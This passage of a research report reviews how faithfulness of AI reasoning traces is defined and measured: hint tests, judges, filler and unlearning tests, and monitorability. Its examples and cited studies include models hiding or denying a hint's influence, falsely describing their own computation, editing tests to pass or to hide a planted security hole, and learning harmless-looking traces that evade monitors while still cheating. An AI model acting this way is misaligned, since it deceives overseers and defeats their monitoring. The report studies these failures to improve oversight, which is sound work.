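where V is the set of all claims and V_sol the set that supports the solution. If the meeting trace contains 20 claims and 8 of them lead to Wednesday, the share is 40%. Berdoz and colleagues use the graph to study how models reason, but it could also be used to produce a shorter account. The three hours would stay in because the claim that the slot is long enough depends on them. The refutation of Monday would go, unless the model had reached Wednesday by elimination.

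This shorter account would be a good argument for meeting on Wednesday but a poor description of how the model chose that day. It would omit the treasurer's absence, which completeness requires, and a simulator could no longer predict the switch to Monday. It could also hide large differences between traces. Berdoz and colleagues show two correct traces from the same model on the same puzzle. Their measure of how closely the reasoning concentrates on the solution is 0.362 for the first and 0.059 for the second. Removing the dead ends could make the second trace look as direct as the first.

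Causal relevance raises a different problem, because the model never worked from the shorter, cleaned-up text. Feng and colleagues' edited traces led to different answers from the originals, so the cleaned-up text can't replace the full trace when a researcher wants to know how the trace affected the model.

For most readers, a sentence about each branch would be enough: the model ruled out Monday because the treasurer was away, started on Tuesday but didn't finish checking it, and chose Wednesday because everyone was free and the room was available for the three hours needed. This account is much shorter than the trace and keeps the reasons that would help a reader predict other answers. The unfinished check is the detail most likely to be lost, because a summarizer could easily write that Tuesday didn't work when the model never determined whether it did.

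## What if the trace states a cause only in part?

A trace can state only part of a cause. In the invented variant of the 66666 problem, a professor's note leads the model to answer 20, but the trace mentions the note only as a second opinion. A hint test must either pass or fail this trace, and neither result describes it well.

### Four grades of partial verbalization

The note could show up incompletely in at least four ways:

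- Bare mention: the trace mentions the note without giving it as a reason. For example, "The professor says 20. Each digit takes four bits, so it's 20."
- Denied influence: the trace mentions the note and claims to set it aside. For example, "The professor says 20, but I'll work it out myself. Five digits times four bits is 20."
- Trace-only acknowledgment: the trace gives the note as a reason, but the answer stage contains only the arithmetic.
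- Unnamed influence: the trace never mentions the note, but because of it the model settles for 5 × 4 = 20 and skips the conversion that would have led to 19.

A denial is worse than a bare mention if it is false, because it adds a misstatement to an omission. But a denial can be true, if the model switched to 20 by chance.

### How a yes-or-no judge scores them

A search for the word "professor" passes both the bare mention and the denial, but a judge that requires a stated reason should fail both. Zaman and Srivastava use such a judge, with instructions adapted from Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Under these instructions, the judge should pass a trace that calls the professor's suggestion important supporting evidence and fail one that claims the model would have picked the same answer anyway. The instructions contain no example of a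 bare mention, so the judge has to decide whether one makes the influence "clear and explicit".

If a model acknowledges an influence only in its trace, it passes with a judge that reads the trace and fails with one that reads only the answer stage. Both kinds of judge fail a model that never names the influence. A strict judge therefore gives a zero to a trace that mentions the note without saying it influenced the answer, the same score it gives to a trace that denies the influence or omits the note.

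Partial mentions are common enough to change some results substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares the two judging methods from *Lie to Me* case by case. In 2,034 cases, a model switched its answer after a hint that cited a professor. The looser method, which relies mostly on a word search, passed 883 of these traces that the stricter judge failed, and the stricter judge passed only two that the looser method failed. Both methods failed 54. So about 43% of these traces probably mention the professor without clearly giving the professor's opinion as a reason, and fewer than 3% seem to leave the professor out altogether.

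In a typical case, the model notes in its trace that the professor suggested B, analyzes some chemical properties and "also" arrives at B. The stricter judge treated the analysis as independent and the mention as incidental, so it failed the trace. That verdict seems right under completeness, because the model had given a different answer without the hint and its analysis was probably not independent.

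The stricter judge can also credit a trace with an acknowledgment that isn't there. When the hint was an answer key in invented metadata, the judge passed 297 traces that the looser method failed. One such trace describes option D as the most consistent with the "expected format", which the judge counted as a reference to the answer key. A reader who didn't know about the key wouldn't learn of it from this phrase.

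Models differ in how often they mention a hint only in part, so the choice of judge can change their ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the looser method, at 98.9%, and seventh under the stricter one, at 68.3%. For professor hints, the stricter judge passed only 24.2% of Qwen's traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the looser method, 20 percentage points higher than under the stricter one. Chua and Evans report 59% for the same model, though with different hints. Young had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate, and recommends reporting the range.

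To detect an unnamed influence, a judge has to look at the argument itself. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) has a rubric for this, written for models that answer questions about images while a user insists on something false. One warning sign is a trace that reaches the right answer from the image, then switches to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence. Another is a description of the image that shifts toward the user's belief when the image isn't really ambiguous. Hedging alone after a correct conclusion doesn't count as a warning sign.

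The equivalent in the 66666 problem would be a trace that reaches 19 and then returns to 20 without a new calculation. The rubric would be less useful for a trace that stops at 5 × 4 = 20, because that error looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Acknowledged in the trace, missing from the answer

In Young's keyword count from *Lie to Me*, models mentioned the hint far more often in their traces than in their answers, but the size of the gap varied widely. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint in 97.8% of its traces and 3.0% of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5% and 72.5%. Young concludes that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers.

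The counts don't establish this, because they include bare mentions and denials. In many of the traces that mention the hint, the model may not have acknowledged any influence. The answer stage is also usually much shorter than the trace, and the model was prompted to select exactly one answer. A model that replies with a single letter hasn't explained anything, so calling the missing mention suppression is misleading. It would be fairer to compare only answers that include an explanation, or to ask the model for one.

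In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models nearly always included. The researchers then inserted, at the start of the trace, a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, while others were extreme, such as a declaration of hatred for humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

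| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models usually gave a different explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one of the rare disclosures, the model refers to an instruction in its private "think" section, so at least in that case it seems to have had access to the inserted text.

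The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. They appear to cover all 100 responses to each request, including those that kept the item, for which the follow-up question makes no sense. If so, counting only the lists that left the item out could raise R1's rate from 35.3% to as much as 63%. The same adjustment would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%, so that result would change little.

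The low rates for extreme reasons are harder to interpret. A model trained to avoid hateful text may avoid repeating it because of that training, and the model had not written this text itself. The experiment shows that a follow-up question is a poor substitute for reading the trace when the trace contains something objectionable, but it is weaker evidence about the ordinary reasons that models write themselves.

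### Failing the hint test, passing other tests

Zaman and Srivastava (ACL 2026) claim that an incomplete trace can still be faithful, and they offer several experiments as evidence. They tested three small instruction-following models (two Llama models and gemma-3-4b) on questions from OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, or black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. About 80% or more of the switched answers failed the hint test in every setting, and nearly all failed with metadata and black squares.

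They then gave the failing traces the filler test and the unlearning test. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings. The rate was highest, about 61%, for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint on ARC-Easy. The same model passed the unlearning test even more often. With the professor hint on OpenbookQA, erasing at least one step changed its answer in 32 of 34 usable cases.

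Some traces could pass the unlearning test by accident. A trace passes if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer, but erasing a step also changes a few answers to unrelated questions. For gemma with the professor hint on ARC-Easy, each erasure changed 7.5% of unrelated answers. At that rate, a five-step trace would pass by accident 1 − 0.925⁵ ≈ 32% of the time, close to gemma's actual pass rate of 33.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, the same calculation gives about 10%, far below its actual pass rate of 94%. The evidence that answers depended on the erased steps is therefore much better for the Llama model than for gemma.

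Zaman and Srivastava also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, though without the unlearning test. The percentages here follow from their counts.

| Questions | Hint | Switched answers | Failed the hint test | Of those usable, passed the filler test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | Professor | 84 | 55 (65%) | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| OpenbookQA | Metadata | 156 | 147 (94%) | 36 of 146 (25%) |
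| OpenbookQA | Black squares | 65 | 65 (100%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| StrategyQA | Professor | 143 | 110 (77%) | 13 of 110 (12%) |
| StrategyQA | Metadata | 173 | 165 (95%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| StrategyQA | Black squares | 52 | 51 (98%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The top row is the most relevant to partial verbalization. All 84 of Qwen's traces in that setting contained words from the professor hint, yet the judge marked 55 of them as failures. If the judge was right, those 55 contained only bare mentions or denials.

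However, the judge was often wrong about individual traces. On 100 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, it had a precision of 36%, a recall of 31% and an accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that the researchers found 16 acknowledgments, of which the judge caught 5, and that it wrongly passed 9 other traces. It still failed about the right share of traces overall (86% instead of 84%) because most of its errors cancelled out. But about 13% of the traces it failed had acknowledged the hint.

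That matters because the other tests were supposed to cover only traces that omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated those tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the pattern hardly changed. This is a good check for most settings, but it can't be done for Qwen with the professor hint on OpenbookQA, where no such traces exist.

Even with a perfect judge, the filler test wouldn't refute the hint test, because an argument slanted by a hint can easily pass the filler test. The result supports Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim that a trace's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove the trace played no part in the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the trace are the real reasons for the answer.

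### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that many traces omit the hint only because a single trace can't include everything. To test this, they let the model answer each hinted question 128 times and kept the n traces that led to the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one acknowledgment is

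faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. Suppose 40 traces lead to the hinted answer and 5 acknowledge the hint. Then faithful@1 is 5/40, or 12.5%, while faithful@16 is about 94%.

With the professor hint, gemma's average rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Qwen3-32B improved steadily with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

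The rise is weak evidence by itself, because repeated sampling can easily produce a score near 0.9. If each trace has a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. In the single-trace test, gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% to 20% of switches, depending on the dataset, and even 17% would give about 95% over 16 independent traces.

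Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that the measure cherry-picks lucky traces. They reply that if acknowledgments were random, scores should rise similarly for every hint, perhaps from different starting points. The curves for the metadata and black-square hints stay flat, which they take as a sign that the type of hint determines whether the model can acknowledge it at all.

But a curve will also be nearly flat if the acknowledgment rate starts low enough. On ARC-Easy, gemma acknowledged the metadata in 10 of 2,282 switches, or about 0.4%. At that rate, 16 attempts would give about a 7% chance of at least one acknowledgment. The different curves show that models acknowledge some hints far more readily than others, which the single-trace scores had already shown.

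Zaman and Srivastava's abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but faithful@k doesn't test this directly because it allows more traces, not longer ones. They avoided longer traces because models may stop early, and forcing them to continue may produce unnatural text.

A reader usually has one trace, not sixteen. If that trace omits the professor, it doesn't help the reader that another attempt might have included the professor. The measure is more useful to a developer who can run the same prompt again, because one acknowledgment among sixteen traces is a good reason to suspect the other fifteen.

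### Influence without a mention

The evidence for unnamed influence is stronger. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes from a hint to an answer by swapping traces between prompts. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the traces the model writes for each, and p_h(·) the probability it gives the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c),

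indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c).

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the hint is added to the prompt but the trace stays as it was without the hint. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the prompt has no hint but the trace is replaced with the one written under the hint's influence. Suppose the probability is 10% at first, 30% when only the hint is added, and 45% when only the trace changes. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

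The researchers used only traces that contained no words from the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect on some datasets and smaller on others. Generally, the direct effect was larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was larger with black squares. The traces also influenced the answer by making the other options less likely.

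In one of their examples, the model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it correctly answers "closed". With metadata pointing to "open", it writes that electricity needs an unobstructed path and concludes that the path must be open. The metadata doesn't appear in the trace, but the word "unobstructed" leads to the answer the metadata suggested. A careful reader could spot the bad argument but couldn't know where it came from.

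That trace, like the others they print, also ends by stating its answer, so a model given such a trace could give the hinted answer more often just by copying the last line. An experiment in *Thought Branches* largely deals with this problem. It used 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter R1-family model followed a professor hint without mentioning it. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, put the beginning into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the trace was included, whereas copying the last line would have produced a jump at the end.

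With the professor hint, Qwen3-32B's traces had a clear indirect effect on StrategyQA, while OpenbookQA had no traces that omitted the hint words. With the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative on both datasets, meaning the traces made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the traces may have a suppressive role. If so, any push toward the hinted answer must have come through the direct route, and the trace would mislead a reader about which answer the model favored.

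### Why omissions are worse for a monitor

A trace can also name influences that had no effect, but for someone monitoring a model this is usually a smaller problem than omitting one that did. Suppose a trace names ten possible influences, of which only the professor's note mattered. The monitor can remove each one from the prompt in turn and rerun the model, finding the note after at most ten attempts, assuming the note can affect the answer on its own. If the trace omits the note, the monitor has no list of influences to test and can't get one by reading the trace more carefully.

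*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives some idea of how much a monitor can miss. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the monitor, read traces in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was deciding whether to be honest or deceptive, each cut off just before the decision. It recognized about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception. Half of the sample was deceptive, so a prediction of deception would have been right about 95% of the time (53 of every 56), and a prediction of honesty about 67% of the time. The monitor therefore did better than chance overall, although the paper describes the 53% figure as no better than chance.

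Superfluous text can still do harm. A long list of innocent reasons can make a biased decision look more carefully considered than it would if the real reason were stated plainly. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, such as blocking a medical recommendation, an invented influence may do more harm than an omitted one.

The argument for the asymmetry also assumes that the monitor relies on explicit mentions of the cause. An unexplained reversal can alert the monitor that something is wrong even when the trace omits the cause.

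### How the definitions judge each grade

Legibility passes all four grades, since a reader can follow a false denial as easily as a true acknowledgment.

A trace can pass the causal relevance test without naming everything that influenced the answer. If the note makes the model settle for the shortcut and the shortcut leads to 20, the multiplication passes even though the trace omits why the model stopped there. If a sentence merely mentions the professor or denies the influence, deleting it may change nothing, because the note is still in the prompt. The sentence would then fail, whether or not the arithmetic passes. A true sentence acknowledging the note's influence may fail for the same reason.

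An acknowledgment that appears only in the trace satisfies completeness, because the definition applies to the trace. The answer stage fails if a reader treats it as a separate explanation. A trace that omits the note fails, as does one that mentions it but denies that it affected the answer. A bare mention is a partial success, because the reader learns that the note was there to be considered but not that it decided the answer.

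A useful test of counterfactual simulatability is whether a simulator can predict what the model would answer without the note. A simulator that reads an acknowledgment can predict the change to 19, but one that sees only the answer stage will probably predict 20. After a bare mention or an unnamed influence, the simulator may still suspect the note, because it can see the note in the original prompt. A denial is the most likely to mislead the simulator, because believing it gives the simulator a specific reason to rule out the note.

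## Do the definitions agree, and which suits which use?

None of the four definitions implies another, as four invented traces show. In each trace, a model gives a school essay a failing grade.

- Too short: the instructions set a minimum of 500 words and the essay has 430. The model writes that the essay is too short, which is the whole cause of the mark. Deleting that sentence changes nothing, because the essay and the minimum are both in the prompt. A simulator already expects a 600-word version to pass, so it gains nothing from the trace.
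- Harsh paragraph: the student's surname biases the model, which writes a harsh paragraph about the essay's structure and fails the essay because of it. With a milder paragraph, the essay would pass. The surname isn't in the trace, so a simulator that trusts the trace wrongly expects the same essay to fail under another name.
- Thin evidence: there is no official minimum, but the model fails all short essays. It writes that the evidence is thin. Short essays usually do contain less evidence, so the trace helps a simulator predict other marks. But it omits the real cause, and deleting the remark wouldn't change the mark.
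- Shorthand: the model works through a marking scheme in its own shorthand, includes everything that counts and relies on each line. Another model can decode the shorthand and predict further marks from it, but the teacher can't read it.

| Trace | Completeness | Causal relevance | Simulatability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Harsh paragraph | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
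| Thin evidence | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Shorthand | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

For any two of the definitions, at least one of these traces passes the first but fails the second, and at least one does the reverse. The definitions are therefore logically independent, but they could still agree on most traces. How often they agree is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly for measures of causal relevance.

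### Checking measures against known reasons

When two measures disagree, it's hard to know which is right, because nobody knows the model's real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, deal with this by editing known reasons into the model. They edit one copy to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy but not the second.

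A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Over a set Z of such pairs, with u the faithful explanation, v the unfaithful one and F the measure, they calculate

D = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)].

A measure that ranked the explanations at random would score 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and none scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. On factual questions, the filler test scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma. The rewording test was the most reliable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight settings, though significantly so in only five. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no measure did significantly better than chance.

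Simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077, largely because of the test's design. The simulator had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations point to "no", so they usually get the same score, which the formula counts as a failure. Using an altered question could distinguish the explanations, because only the Berlin copy should agree that Berlin is the capital.

Ties probably also explain much of the advantage of graded measures over yes-or-no ones. Qwen's score on the filler test was 0.824 when the test recorded how far the answer's probability moved, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

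The benchmark depends on the edits working, and they often seem to have failed on one of the four tasks. Most of the explanations were also written to fit the edits rather than produced by the models.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) checks several tests against faithfulness labels for individual explanations. It measures agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On logic questions, inserting mistakes agreed best with the labels for three of the four models, but its kappa never exceeded 30. The kappa for cutting the explanation short ranged from −14.6 to 12.5. Random guessing scored −15.3 for one model, so many of these differences may be noise.

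### Training on one measure, testing on others

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether a model that learns to do better on one measure also improves on others. Their method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

1. Sample several traces for each question.
2. Score them with one measure of faithfulness.
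3. Train the model to imitate the highest-scoring trace or, in another version, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score the trained model's new traces with the other measures.

They used three small instruction-following models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six measures. Four of the measures were Lanham and colleagues' tests, which cut, corrupt, reword or replace the trace. The other two were the unlearning test and a comparison of how much each word of the prompt contributes to the trace and to the answer. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on the judge.

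Training on one measure seems to bring some improvement on others, but the gains are small. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning test improved the scores on Lanham and colleagues' tests and the word comparison in 47 of 55 cases. Among Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. The cases share models and questions, so they aren't independent. The largest average gain on the unlearning test from training on another measure was 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1.

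Two of the tests seem to conflict. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model does well on the rewording test by keeping its answer the same, but does well on the other three by changing it. A model could therefore improve on those three partly by becoming easier to disturb. When the researchers merged two Llama models, one trained on the cutting test and the other on the filler test, the cutting score rose from 0.12 for the original model to 0.38. The rewording score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from the ideal of zero.

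Several measures improve together, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of these shared gains to traces that fit their own answers better. In one example, the correct answer to a question about improving one's health is a spa trip. Before training, the model chose that answer but wrote that a spa might not improve health in general. After training, it connected the trip to a fact in the question, that rest is good for health. The measures may therefore agree mainly on a fairly modest requirement, that a trace shouldn't contradict its own answer.

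By this report's definitions, five of the six measures test causal relevance, so FaithMATE shows partial agreement within one definition. It doesn't show whether a model trained for completeness would also become easier to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, concludes more broadly that no single measure is sufficient for every task and application.

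### Consistency plus influence

Another approach is to combine requirements. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, call the answer that a passage supports its stance. An output is consistent if the trace, the explanation and the final answer have the same stance, or if a later part openly explains why it departs from an earlier one. To test influence, they start the trace with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. The argument has influence if the stance of the new reasoning or the new answer differs from the original. A model passes on a question only if

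χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1,

where o is the normal output, o′ is the output after the flawed argument, χ is consistency and κ is influence. They count only cases where the flawed argument contradicts the model's original stance.

Han and colleagues tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 questions from seven tasks, and 49.7% of the cases failed. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73.3%, and Mistral's Magistral-Small least often, at 26.1%. Pass rates were 24.2% for writing code and 28.1% for mathematics, but 70.2% for legal decisions. Once the researchers controlled for model and task, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the score (0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

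In most failures, the model responded inconsistently to the flawed argument, for example by dropping it without comment. Han and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning contributes, because it usually rewards the right answer whether or not the trace supports it. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples reduced the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. But MiMo with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%, so the decline may depend on combining the two kinds of training.

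The formula also penalizes some open corrections. Suppose a model that normally answers 19 in the 66666 problem reads a planted argument for 20, explains that the argument overlooks the leading zero, and answers 19. The output is consistent, but the stance hasn't changed, so κ is 0 and the model fails. The same response would pass Xiong and colleagues' test, which also plants false reasoning in a trace. Models are probably most likely to respond this way when they can check the answer, so this may account for part of the low score in mathematics. It can't account for most of the failures overall, because inconsistency was more common.

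RFEval doesn't test completeness. A model that follows a professor's note without mentioning it can still produce a trace, an explanation and an answer that agree with each other.

### Requiring everything at once

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require four properties together. Their position paper, which develops an argument first made in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), defines them roughly as follows:

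- Causal relevance: changing a step, for example to its opposite, changes the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the trace discloses all the critical causes, though not every computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Luo and colleagues call a trace sound if every concept it cites as an influence did affect the answer. A trace that is sound in this sense can still contain bad logic.

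Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether soundness is necessary. They write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four properties "jointly necessary". If soundness were necessary, an accurate record of a mistaken shortcut would be unfaithful, which would conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show how the model went wrong. Barez and colleagues probably don't mean to require soundness, since their short summary of faithfulness requires only the important causes and a correct description of how they relate.

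Dependence is also hard to separate from completeness in Barez and colleagues' example. A model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies 32 into its last step and gives it as the answer without mentioning the false line. Barez and colleagues conclude that the written steps aren't the fundamental reasons for the answer. But if someone changed the last step to 30, the model would probably answer 30. The trace fails mainly because it leaves out where the 32 came from.

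A combined standard is also demanding. If each of the four properties held in 80% of traces, independently of the others, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, would have all of them. A bare failure also wouldn't tell a reader what was wrong. Barez and colleagues partly address this with a table of what each kind of failure still allows a reader to conclude, adapted here:

| Failure | Properties violated | How to detect it | What the trace is still good for |
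|---|---|---|---|
| The model rationalizes a biased answer | Dependence, relevance, completeness | Plant hints or reorder the options | Actively misleading about how the model decided |
| The model silently corrects an error | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Look for inconsistent steps | Partly useful: the answer is correct, but the stated route may be wrong |
| The model takes an unstated shortcut | Completeness | Examine the model's internal activity | Useful after checking: incomplete but not false |

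This is more practical than the definition, but two of the rows seem too favorable. Researchers know the answer is correct after a silent correction because they search for such corrections among correct answers. But an ordinary reader who notices a contradiction can't tell whether the model relied on the right step or the wrong one.

The evidence for shortcuts includes a case where the model's account was false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough lookup, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with a separate calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

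### Three ways to hide reasoning

Another way to choose a definition is to start from what could go wrong. Max Nadeau, adapting a distinction from Lanham and colleagues, describes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning:

- Reasoning that does no work: writing the trace doesn't help the model reach its answer.
- Hidden parallel reasoning: writing the trace gives the model room for extra computation, but the intermediate results don't appear in the text.
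- Encoded reasoning: the model stores intermediate results in its choice of words, in a form that an ordinary reader can't decode.

Causal relevance is the natural test for whether an answer depends on the reasoning trace. If it doesn't, altering the trace leaves the answer unchanged. Such a trace may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, in which case it does little harm.

Hidden parallel reasoning violates completeness, but a hint test detects it only if the model uses the planted hint in the hidden part. The filler test can provide other evidence of it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after special training.

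Legibility catches encoded reasoning if the text looks strange. If the text looks like ordinary prose, the rewording test is a better check. Simulatability isn't designed to detect any of the three, though a simulator's wrong predictions might indicate that something is missing.

Nadeau considers encoded reasoning the most worrying, since it would let a model carry out a long series of steps without oversight. That makes sense for elaborate plots but is less convincing for bias, because rejecting a job candidate for a bad reason doesn't take many steps.

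### Monitorability instead of faithfulness

Some researchers think faithfulness is the wrong target. Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that the target should be whether an observer can detect specific properties of a model's behavior. Korbak and colleagues made a related case the same year in a paper that, according to Gizmodo, described trace monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) similarly argues that consistent faithfulness is a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need to meet. It treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with planning or memory, and asks whether it contains enough information for monitoring.

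Suppose a coding agent can't get its program to pass a test. It writes in its reasoning trace that it will edit the test instead, and does so. A monitor can catch this from the trace even if the trace leaves out most of what led to the decision.

But a trace can reveal an act while hiding the motive. Suppose the agent edits the test to hide a security hole it planted. The monitor reports an ordinary shortcut, and the developer forbids the agent to edit tests. The security hole is still there, and the agent may protect it another way. The trace was monitorable enough to detect the edit, but it didn't show what the agent might do next.

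A good monitorability score may also no longer hold after further training. Barez and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues used traces to detect cheating by agents trained with reinforcement learning. When Baker's team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat.

### What OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported on monitorability in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definition, in which lower monitorability means that the trace contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. This is close to completeness, but it covers only misconduct, so leaving out a harmless cause doesn't count against the model.

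OpenAI tested Astra normally and with incentives to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. For most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor had the full context.

OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. It found no evidence of encoded reasoning and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This is reassuring about one of Nadeau's three kinds, but a model can also hide reasoning by not writing it down.

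OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Fewer violations don't necessarily make up for lower monitorability. In an invented example, an older model misbehaves 100 times and its traces reveal 90 of the incidents, while a newer model misbehaves 40 times and its traces reveal 24. Undetected incidents rise from 10 to 16 even though the newer model misbehaves less.

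Forkast also reports the card's measure of trace controllability, which rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and describes the rise as an improvement. But if the measure reflects how well a model can control what it writes in its trace, a higher score could mean that monitoring is harder, because the same ability would help a model keep incriminating material out.

Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.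 To make scores comparable, such a standard would have to specify which misbehavior to test, which monitor to use and what that monitor can see.

### Matching the definition to the use

Monitorability suits misconduct detection because it covers both whether a trace discloses the misconduct and whether the monitor can read it. Causal relevance helps show how much to trust a trace that looks innocent. If a model can complete a harmful task without a trace, an innocent trace is little evidence of good behavior. If it fails without one, it probably has to write down at least part of the plan. Developers could check whether the model needs the trace by running the same harmful tasks with the trace removed.

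Simulatability is the obvious choice for predicting behavior in new cases, provided the altered questions resemble the cases that matter and the simulator resembles the eventual reader. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines faithful self-description as agreement between a model's account of itself and its behavior on other inputs. A developer can improve this agreement by correcting the account or by changing the behavior to match it. Either would help someone predict the model's next decision. But if a model falsely claims to ignore gender, training it to ignore gender doesn't make its explanations of past decisions true.

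An engineer debugging an error needs to know where it entered the reasoning. Causal relevance is the best starting point, since resampling can find the step that led to the error. Soundness would be the wrong requirement, because the engineer wants to see the mistake in the trace.

Causal relevance isn't enough to locate an error that happens before the trace begins. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Changing that sentence might well change what the car does, so the sentence could pass a test of causal relevance. But engineers relying on it would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the real failure was in the classification. To find the fault, they need an account that includes the classification, or a way to inspect the vision system.

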